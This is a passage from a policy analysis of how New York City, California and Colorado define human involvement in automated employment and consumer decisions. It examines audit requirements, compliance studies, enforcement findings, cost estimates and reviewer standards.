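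### How the rules narrowed "substantially assist"

The Council didn't define "substantially assist or replace", so the department did so in its rules. Under the final version of April 2023, an employer uses a tool in this way only if it:

- relies solely on the output and considers no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

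The department's first draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (September 2022), included all three situations, but the third was broader then because it covered using an output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. Mondaq's *New York Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI Employment Law* noted that the draft appeared to limit the law to cases where the output is the most important factor.

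The department removed "or modify" in its second *Notice of Public Hearing* (December 2022), explaining only that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused". Suppose a manager ranks five finalists after interviewing them, then sees the software's scores and moves the third candidate up to second. The score has clearly modified the manager's conclusion, but an employer that doesn't want an audit can now argue that the score didn't overrule that conclusion.

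The final rule covered fewer ways of using software than the drafts did, but it loosened the technical half of the definition, so more kinds of software could qualify. Both drafts covered only software whose inputs and parameters someone had refined through cross-validation (checking a model against data held back from its training) or with training and testing data. The final rule dropped that condition, and the department described the change as an expansion.

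Under New York City's rules, screening applicants counts as an employment decision at any stage, so an employer needs an audit for software that filters CVs even if a person makes every final choice. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, courts still have to work out which step in a hiring process is the decision. New York's rules avoid much of that difficulty for people who have applied for a specific job, but they don't cover employers searching a CV bank for people to approach.

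### Working through the weights

Suppose an employer scores each applicant on several factors and adds up the results. If nothing overrules that total, only the second situation matters.

| Weight of the software's score | Weight of the other factors | Does the score outweigh every other factor? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Interview 25, work sample 25 | Yes, so the law applies |
| 34 percent | Interview 33, work sample 33 | Yes, so the law applies |
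| One third | Interview one third, work sample one third | No |
| 40 percent | Interview 40, work sample 20 | No |
| 20 percent | Ten factors at 8 percent each | Yes, so the law applies |

Because the test is comparative, a score worth 20 percent can trigger the law while a score worth 40 percent doesn't. If the employer in the fourth row replaced its human interviewer with a second program that scores recorded interviews, each program would have a weight of 40 percent and neither would outweigh the other. On a literal reading, the law would then cover neither program, although software would supply 80 percent of the assessment. The department might treat the two programs as one tool, but the rule's wording doesn't require that.

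A factor's formal weight can also differ a lot from its actual influence. The employer with three equal factors might mark each out of 100. If interview scores run from 70 to 76 and work sample scores from 80 to 86, each of those two factors can move an applicant's total by at most two points. If the software's scores run from 20 to 95, they can move it by 25, so the software decides almost the whole ranking with a third of the formal weight. Many recruiters assign no numbers themselves and simply read a CV with the software's score beside it. The department's guidance repeats the phrase "substantially assists or replaces" without explaining how to measure weight in such a case.

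Equal weighting is harder to arrange honestly than the table suggests, because every applicant has to receive all three assessments. If the software's score alone determines who gets an interview, the employer relies solely on the score at that stage. In a comment on the city's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year and said it needed data analytics to process them. An employer of that size can't interview everyone. It could give recruiters' opinions of the CVs the same weight as the score, but the recruiters would have to actually read every CV.

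The law still covers a tool if an employee clicks "approve" on every rejection and considers nothing except the score, because the employer is then relying solely on the tool's output. On paper, New York's test therefore handles nominal review better than a literal reading of "solely automated" does. Its weakness is that only the employer can see whether the employee considered anything else.

### What lawyers told employers

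The law firm Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023), published two weeks after the final rules, pointed out that an employer can apparently use a tool without an audit outside the three situations covered by the definition. The firm had submitted comments on the second draft. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) advised employers to establish whether their use met the definition before deciding how to get an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recommended listing all hiring software and analysing how each tool's output "is weighed and used in practice".

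A competent lawyer first checks whether a statute covers the client, and doing so is not advice to evade it. Under New York City's law, however, the client can change the answer without changing the software, either by actually relying less on the score or by describing the same process differently. Relying less on the score might serve the law's purpose if the people who take over are less biased than the tool. Describing the process differently benefits only the employer, and outsiders cannot tell the two responses apart.

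### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They acted as job seekers but did not submit applications, and they spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

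An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, so nobody can conclude that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, which have different legal consequences.

| Why a job seeker might find nothing | Is the employer complying? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated decision tool | Yes |
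| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | No, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that its use is outside the definition | Only if it is right |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds the results | No |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Yes, as far as the notice is concerned |
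| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Doubtful, since the rules require the audit summary to be "clear and conspicuous" |

The number of employers that the law covered is unknown. If only 18 of the 391 used tools in one of the three situations, every covered employer could have published its audit, but if 180 did, only a tenth had. The students would have found the same 18 reports in both cases. Searching harder would help locate hard-to-find documents, but it wouldn't show whether the third row applies, because that depends on how each employer weighs a score, which isn't on any website.

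Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, but nobody checked whether they were right. Some may use no such software, and others may use it but give it too little weight for the law to cover them. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The study can't show whether this change made hiring there any fairer.

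A few employers seem to have misunderstood the test. Some published statements saying they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That would matter under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it isn't enough in New York, where the law also covers a tool whose score counts more than any other factor. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

The figure of 18 isn't a good estimate for the city as a whole. The researchers drew their sample largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. They also included employers from a pilot study that had searched for published audits, which would tend to raise the share that had them. But the students could have missed documents, and follow-up emails produced two more audit reports.

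Some employers that publish no audit are probably breaking the law. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the penalty for non-compliance could in theory reach $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). They add that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and that a published audit with a low impact ratio might help someone bring one.

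Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by a system's purpose, so that it covers any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the uncertainty, since an outsider would only need to know that the employer uses the software. It would also require audits of scores that recruiters ignore, though perhaps the added burden would be modest when several employers can share an audit of the same tool.

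Connecticut has chosen a standard in between. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the state's new law as partly derived from New York's. From October 2027, the law will apply to outputs that are a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A score with a weight of one third could well be a substantial factor, but the employer would still be the first to judge whether its own use is covered.

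### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the largest study of the audits themselves. They searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 audit reports, which covered 116 separate audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had audits among these, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software. This gap has the same problem as the Cornell figures, because applicant tracking software doesn't always score people, and a company that uses scores may not give them enough weight for the law to apply.

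The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could match only 13 with a report for 2024. They interpret this as mixed adherence to the annual requirement. They may be right, but some employers could have stopped using the tool or given its score less weight, and either change would have meant they no longer needed an audit.

About 53 percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The figures differ partly because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53 percent. Missing data makes both figures hard to interpret. About 83 percent of the audits lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

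Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much it relies on a tool's score, but even a complete audit shows little about how the employer combines that score with human judgement. For tools that score applicants, the rules require auditors to calculate how many people in each group score above the median, and auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The results don't show whether a particular employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, or how often its recruiters reverse the tool's choices.

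### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 had been ineffective (Audit Report 2024-N-6). The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published bias audits. The department had taken their names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department reviewed audits badly, but it doesn't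 cover employers that published nothing. The 17 potential violations also don't necessarily mean that 17 companies were at fault.

The department depended on complaints about the silent employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call routing would help, but the department's guidance also asks applicants for the name and type of the tool, which an employer withholds when it unlawfully sends no notice.

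The department also made little use of the city's technology office when deciding whether a tool was covered. Cunningham and Witt list this among the audit's main findings. Technical experts could establish whether a program makes predictions and how it produces a score. They would be less help in judging how much weight the score carries, because that depends on how recruiters use it. Investigators would need to interview the recruiters and look at past decisions.

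### What the city has changed

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because people can't tell from an employer's silence whether that silence is lawful, so a department that waits for complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

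The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more consultation with the technology office, and more investigative methods, including interviews and demonstrations of tools. Interviews could show how much weight a score actually has. But the department declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding non-compliance without them. An employer that wrongly decides it is outside the definition is therefore still unlikely to hear from the city unless someone complains.

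Law firms and consultants have tended to present the audit as a warning of tougher enforcement. They have a commercial interest in employers taking it that way, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits of hiring tools. In August 2026, eight months after the audit, Cunningham and Witt still wrote only that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires further research, in the form of a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

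## California's rules on automated decision technology

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent about two years settling on a definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). An early draft covered most software that helps people make decisions about others. The version the agency's board adopted in July 2025 covers software only when nobody with the necessary knowledge and authority properly reviews its output.

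The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, left this choice to the agency. It directs the agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights for businesses' use of ADMT, "including profiling", and sets no condition about human involvement.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The summer 2023 draft covered technology that makes or carries out a decision, or that "facilitates" a human one. That would include a score that a manager reads alongside other material and mostly ignores. By the time the agency formally proposed the rules in November 2024, the wording had changed to "substantially facilitate", meaning the output had to be a key factor in the person's decision. Coverage therefore depended on how much weight the person gave the software, which was close to New York City's approach.

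Businesses still objected to the draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on work by the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom. According to Mondaq, the board had seemed ready to go ahead with far-reaching rules before its meeting on 4 April 2025, but it told its staff to make a long list of cuts. The National Law Review reports that Newsom wrote to the agency that he was "pleased" with the decision to narrow the ADMT rules. In May, the staff returned with a revised draft that used the wording "substantially replace".

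| Version | Technology covered | A score that a manager reads with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Makes or carries out a decision, or facilitates a human one | Covered |
| November 2024 | Carries out a decision, replaces a human one, or substantially facilitates one | Covered if the score is a key factor |
| May 2025, adopted in July | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking | Not covered if the manager's review meets the new test |

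The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* defends the change by calling the use of ADMT without human involvement "a higher-risk use". It also cites simpler implementation and closer alignment with other jurisdictions. Colorado's privacy rules were one of the agency's models. The document's explanation of the new definition offers no evidence that a decision nobody reviews is riskier than one whose reviewer nearly always follows the score.

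The agency says it may revisit the definition. For that reason, one board member was comfortable with narrow rules, saying at the May meeting, "I'd rather start at a lower place than at a higher one" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

### The three-part test

Technology "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement", in the wording quoted by Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm. A person's involvement counts only if the person:

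- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer has to meet all three requirements. An employee who clicks "approve" on every rejection fails the second, however senior they are. A careful reviewer who needs a manager's permission to depart from the software probably fails the third. "Substantially replace" therefore covers decisions in which a person took part but didn't meet all three requirements. This makes the definition somewhat broader than the agency's description, which is use "without any human involvement".

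The test doesn't depend on how much the reviewer relies on the software. If a manager understands how to read employees' promotion scores, goes through each personnel file, and then follows the score because it has usually been right, the employer isn't using ADMT, even if the scores settle nearly every promotion. In New York City, a promotion tool with that much influence would probably need a bias audit. A supporter of the California definition compared it to the federal "principal basis" test, but the two can lead to different results, because an output can be the principal basis for a decision even when somebody has analysed that output properly.

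The definition excludes ordinary tools such as calculators, unless they replace human decisionmaking. Some businesses wanted the agency to drop that condition, arguing that a decision based solely on a calculator shouldn't be covered, even if it is unwise to decide that way. The agency kept the condition so that a business couldn't set up one of the listed tools to make important decisions by itself. This seems right, because a formula that automatically rejects everyone below a certain total does the same job as more sophisticated software.

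### What coverage requires

The duties apply only when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision" about someone. The final rules cover decisions on financial services, housing, education, employment, independent contracting and healthcare. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list, and clarified that advertising doesn't count. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027, so the rules have no enforcement record yet.

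Before using the technology, a business must give a notice that explains the purpose, what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what happens to people who opt out. Anyone affected can later ask how the technology processed their information and what the outcome was. The business can leave out trade secrets and some security information. The agency dropped an earlier draft's requirement for a separate notice after an adverse decision.

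People can opt out of a business's use of the technology, with exceptions. For example, a business needn't offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with the other relevant information, and can change the decision. Staff told the board that these criteria match the definition's test of human involvement. So if such a reviewer examines the output before the decision is made, the rules don't apply, but if the reviewer only hears appeals afterwards, the rules still apply and the business is excused only from offering the opt-out.

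As under the UK's new articles, reviewing only the cases of people who ask can be much cheaper than reviewing every case. But the business still has to send notices and answer requests for information.

A business may not need to offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses the technology for hiring, admissions, pay or the allocation of work. It can refuse opt-outs if it uses the technology only for the purpose set out in the exception, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that meets these conditions when filtering CVs might gain little from adding a human reviewer, except that it would avoid the notice and access duties.

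Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily remove the separate duty to carry out a risk assessment. That duty applies to ADMT used for significant decisions and to certain automated processing based on systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers. The agency has said that profiling isn't limited to solely automated processing, so some workplace software will need an assessment even if a manager reviews everything it produces.

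### Can a business exempt itself?

The California Privacy Protection Agency invited comments on the narrower text in May and June 2025. Its *FSOR Appendix B* summarises them and gives the agency's replies. Critics said companies could now "self-certify" that the rules didn't apply to them, and that even "glancing involvement" by a human would be enough. Several compared this to what employers had done under New York City's law.

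The point about glancing involvement is mistaken, because the test requires analysis and a glance isn't enough. The point about self-certification is stronger. The agency answered that a business using ADMT as defined cannot self-certify out of coverage, because doing so would violate the CCPA. This is true, but a legal prohibition doesn't guarantee compliance. Businesses still classify themselves, as they do in the UK and New York City, and one that thinks its reviewers meet the test sends no notice.

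The agency can investigate, and it can demand a full risk assessment from any business that has to prepare one. The yearly filings these businesses must submit contain little more than the number of assessments, the activities and types of data they covered, and an executive's certification. When a board member asked in May how the agency would keep risk assessments from becoming a paperwork exercise, staff pointed to its enforcement powers but also said they were assuming that "businesses are acting in good faith". That assumption matters even more when businesses apply the definition of ADMT, because a business that thinks it has no ADMT won't prepare an ADMT assessment for the agency to check.

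Critics also wanted the rule to explicitly require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and that developers thoroughly describe how the technology reaches its decisions. The agency refused because, in its view, the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources".

This answer is better than the one on self-certification. An employer whose reviewers spend four seconds on each case would struggle to call that analysis, and the agency has put its reading on record. But few managers will look for that reading in a 141-page appendix, and the word "necessary" doesn't specify how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day. The reading also doesn't replace the developer's description, and it is unclear whether a reviewer who can't tell what lowered a score knows how to "interpret and use" it.

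The same critics raised automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. The agency replied that existing law prohibits unlawful discrimination and that risk assessments must consider it. The reply doesn't address automation bias, because a reviewer who defers to a faulty score can harm people of every race and sex equally. The requirement to analyse the output with other information does address the problem indirectly, but the agency didn't explain how to distinguish a reviewer who analysed the output and agreed with it from one who merely deferred to it.

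The agency called the test a "clear performance-based standard". Such a standard normally sets a result and lets businesses decide how to achieve it. But the result required here, that someone has thought about the case, is hard to observe. The agency could have asked businesses to show, for instance, how often their reviewers catch errors deliberately placed among real outputs. The definition requires neither this kind of measurement nor records of the review.

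### Objections from business

Some business commenters thought the test too vague. They wanted reviewers to consider "necessary" rather than "relevant" information, since a reviewer might never finish reviewing everything relevant to a decision. Others suggested that the test should be met if a reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", even if they did not look at each result.

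The agency was right to turn down the second suggestion, because a trained employee who examined one rejection in a hundred could have exempted all the others from the rules. Its answer on relevance is less convincing. The agency said that the reviewer clearly doesn't have to analyse "all" information, but the rule's wording is "any other information that is relevant", which most people would read as all the relevant information. Perhaps the agency only meant that reviewers can ignore irrelevant information. If it meant that they can also skip some relevant information, it is unclear from the rule how much.

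Commenters on both sides called the idea of human involvement vague, which is some evidence that it is. Businesses with few staff also asked how anyone would assess it in practice. The agency considered further clarification unnecessary. After this round of comments, it made only one change to the definition, specifying that profiling counts as ADMT only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

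The complaint that the definition is too broad is weaker. Commenters feared that it would cover inventory systems, hiring platforms and other tools that companies have used for decades. The agency replied that the duties apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement, which excludes inventory systems. A hiring platform that rejects people without human involvement is covered, but the fact that companies have long used such tools is no reason to exempt it.

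One commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. The agency pointed out that the CCPA isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions. The agency has a good case on the wording, but its argument also helps its critics, because if the statute allows rules on software that merely influences a human decision, the agency chose the narrower definition as a matter of policy and can't claim the law required it.

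### How much the narrowing saved

Staff estimated in May 2025 that the revised rules would cost businesses about $1.2 billion in their first year, down from about $3.5 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The National Law Review reports a saving of about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, and of 83 percent for the ADMT rules alone. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described those rules as "cut to the bone".

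Much of the 64 percent is unrelated to human involvement. The package also contained rules on cybersecurity audits, and staff explained at the May meeting that they had reduced the estimated hours per audit by 25 percent and spread the first audits over three years. They also now assumed that every business already had a security framework, which lowered the estimated cost of all the audits without changing what the rules required. Phasing in the audits postpones costs as well as reducing them, so the first-year figure overstates the saving. The California Privacy Protection Agency's estimate of the total cost over ten years fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, or about 50 percent.

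The staff's presentation and the Final Statement of Reasons both attribute the fall in ADMT costs to the new definition and the limit to significant decisions together, without giving a separate figure for the definition. Staff also stressed the removal of behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their past activity. This removal could account for much of the saving because many businesses advertise this way.

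The 83 percent saving seems to come largely from a new assumption about how many businesses the rules cover. Staff had earlier modelled three scenarios, in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of the businesses subject to the CCPA came under the ADMT rules. They now assumed 10 percent. The average of the three earlier figures is about 58 percent, and a fall from 58 to 10 is a drop of 83 percent.

The 10 percent figure is also an estimate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists 52,326 businesses subject to the CCPA, and the Final Statement of Reasons takes a tenth of that number to reach 5,233 firms, based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise". Staff told the board that the estimate was preliminary and that they had had little time, and Urban said the 10 percent surprised her.

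By a very rough estimate, the definition accounts for at most about 45 percent of the $4.9 billion in total savings. The ADMT rules make up about $448 million of the final ten-year cost. If that is what remained after an 83 percent cut, the earlier figure was about $2.6 billion, and the ADMT changes saved about $2.2 billion. The definition probably saved a good deal less than that, because the $2.2 billion also includes savings from the other ADMT cuts.

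The estimate also depends on what reviewers do. If half of the businesses that rely on human review have reviewers who fail the three-part test, the rules cover many more than 5,233 firms and will cost more than the agency expects, at least for the firms that comply. CalChamber called the economic analysis "paper-thin" when the board adopted the rules. It was worried about harm to jobs and businesses, but the agency's estimate of how many businesses the definition leaves out is also poorly supported.

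### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's legislature has dealt with workplace decisions separately. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 of 2025 would have given workers notice of automated decision systems and a right to appeal. The version that the agency's staff described in May 2025 would have barred employers from relying "primarily" on such a system for hiring, promotion, discipline or termination. The bill passed both houses, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that his objections included the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements.

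McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947, which covers only discipline and termination. Newsom approved it on 30 September, and it is now Chapter 859 of the state's 2026 statutes (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes it as the first such law in the country.

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or peer reviews. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, adds that the worker must receive written notice. The notice must disclose that the employer primarily used AI, describe the data involved, and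 name a person who can explain the decision.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the systems the bill covers as ones that "assist or replace" human judgement, so the bill doesn't depend on the absence of a human in the way the agency's definition does. If an employer adds a human reviewer, a dismissal that the bill would otherwise prohibit becomes lawful, but the employer must still tell the worker about the software.

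| How an employer dismisses a worker | The agency's ADMT rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides and nobody reviews it | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | Prohibited |
| An employee approves the output without analysing it | The same | Probably prohibited |
| A manager analyses the output and the personnel file, but relies mainly on the output | Not covered | Allowed, with corroboration and written notice |
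| A manager gives the output little weight | Not covered | No duty to corroborate or notify |

SB 947 adds most in the third row, where the agency's rules give the worker nothing. It fills only part of the gap that critics of those rules described, since it doesn't cover hiring, promotion or pay. An employer can also still avoid giving notice by saying it didn't rely primarily on the software. This raises the same problem as in New York City, where it is hard to measure how much weight a manager gives a score.

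The review is more concrete than analysis because the reviewer has to find support outside the software's output, and an employer can keep a record of that support for a court to read. But a reviewer can corroborate a decision without testing it, since a manager who searches three years of evaluations for reasons to dismiss someone will often find a few.

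## Colorado's three tests for the human's role

Since 2023, Colorado has adopted three different tests for how a person's involvement changes a company's duties. Its privacy rules let a company refuse an opt-out request if a person gives the case real consideration. The 2024 AI act and its January 2027 replacement apply based on what the software contributes to a decision, so a company can't avoid them merely by having a person decide. But under the attorney general's rules for the new act, how well a person reviews a decision can again affect whether the act applies.

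### The 2023 privacy rules

The Colorado Privacy Act lets people opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a lease. The attorney general's rules, in force since July 2023, sort this profiling into three categories:

- *solely automated processing*, with no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention;
- *human reviewed automated processing*, where a person reviews the processing without meeting the standard for human involvement;
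- *human involved automated processing*, where a person gives "meaningful consideration" to the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome.

A company can refuse an opt-out only if the processing falls in the "human involved" category. The "human reviewed" category covers nominal review, such as a letting agent who clicks through the software's rejections. This category changes little legally, because the company must honour the opt-out just as it would if no human had reviewed the decision. But because the rules list it separately, a company can hardly argue that such review amounts to involvement.

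Because the person may consider the data *or* the output, an agent who considers a score carefully without opening the applicant's file could arguably qualify. A company that refuses an opt-out must still explain the logic of the profiling and the human's role, so the applicant at least learns that a score existed. The rules don't protect job applicants or employees, because the Colorado Privacy Act excludes them.

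### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, as the country's first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The act defined a substantial factor broadly, as anything AI-generated that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome. A landlord's scoring software could therefore qualify even if the letting agent read the whole file and disagreed with the score.

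One exception depended on the human's role and resembled condition (c) in the EU's AI Act. The exception covered software that detects patterns in past decisions, if it was not intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review.

The legislature postponed the act's duties to 30 June 2026 and then rewrote the act. The framework for the new version came from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill from March. The bill introduced on 1 May already contained the final definitions of material influence and meaningful human review. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

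Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as technology that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The bill's duties mostly apply to "covered" ADMT, which materially influences a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

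An output materially influences a decision if it is a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. It can do so by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The 2024 act covered outputs that *could* alter the outcome, while the 2026 act covers those that *do* affect it. Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a low score, but the letting agent phones two previous landlords and would have refused her anyway. If "affects the outcome" means that the result would otherwise have been different, the 2026 act doesn't cover the score. A broader reading, which includes scores that influence how the decision is made, fits the wording better. The act lists scoring as a way of affecting an outcome, and the end of the list concerns how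 people make a decision rather than what they decide. The broader reading is also more practical, because a landlord could rarely be sure what would have happened without the software, and therefore whether the act applied.

Neither condition depends on whether a person makes the final decision. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's.

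### How the rules brought the reviewer back

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and showing that other factors mattered more isn't enough. Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it isn't "a substantial factor", and it may not be one when independent factors played "a significantly larger role".

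The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, and Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Suppose a software score counts for 20 percent of a landlord's assessment, and references and income count for the other 80. The act would cover the score under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 the landlord could argue that the score isn't covered. Standard 2 stretches the statute, because most people would consider a fifth of an assessment more than minimal, and a court might decide that the department went too far.

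Under Standard 2, coverage also depends on the human's role. The factors in the August proposal are whether the decision-maker analysed independent information, understood the subject and had the authority to change the decision. This resembles California's three-part test, except that in Colorado the independent information also has to matter more than the score.

| Text | Agent approves every output unread | Agent reads the file but relies mainly on the score | Agent relies mainly on other evidence |
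|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 privacy rules | Landlord must honour an opt-out | Landlord may refuse it, with an explanation | Landlord may refuse it, with an explanation |
| SB 24-205 | Covered | Covered | Covered if the score assisted the decision and could have changed it |
| SB 26-189 under Standard 2 | Covered | Covered | Perhaps not covered, if the landlord can show it |

The landlord bears the burden of showing this because both proposed standards came with a presumption. The presumption applied when an output, such as a score or recommendation, concerned the individual, was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used to screen what they saw, and was consistent with the outcome. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, this description fits most screening tools in applicant tracking systems.

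Crenshaw objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It would apply even when a trained reviewer independently agreed with accurate software, which he said penalises accuracy and weakens the incentive to review at all. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only requires the company to produce evidence, and no other party has any. The Amsterdam appeal court placed the burden on Uber in much the same way.

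A company could also rebut the presumption fairly easily by having reviewers record their own view before they see the score. Standard 1 listed this as an example of useful evidence. Standard 2's list was weaker because it included evidence that the outcome was consistent with other substantial information. A long tenant file will often contain something consistent with a refusal, whatever the real reason for the refusal.

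The recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. Staney quotes a presumption that applies when the output is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", and concludes that the state assumes a score mattered if a recruiter saw it. He doesn't mention the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome, which Crenshaw had wanted removed. If the department removed only that condition, the presumption became broader, since it would also apply when a recruiter overrode the score.

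Staney writes that to rebut it, an employer needs evidence about what other sources of information the recruiter had, how much time was available for the decision, and whether the recruiter had the power to depart from the score. Including time improves on tests that leave it out, such as the five criteria in the ICO's draft guidance.

### A reviewer who "does not default to the system output"

After an adverse outcome, such as a refused lease or materially worse terms, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The affected person can then request meaningful human review and reconsideration, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. Offering this later review, however good, therefore doesn't take a company outside the act's scope, and a company that does it poorly may break the law.

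The reviewer needs the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, the reviewer must also:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training to conduct the review;
- "not default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

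The third requirement addresses automation bias more directly than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which only requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it. But the requirement, like the European and Californian tests, is hard to apply to a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software.

To make the review provable, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required companies to keep records of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, time stamps, the primary evidence available, and a written justification. Reviewers had to give reasons specific to the evidence, and no ADMT could assist them. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate.

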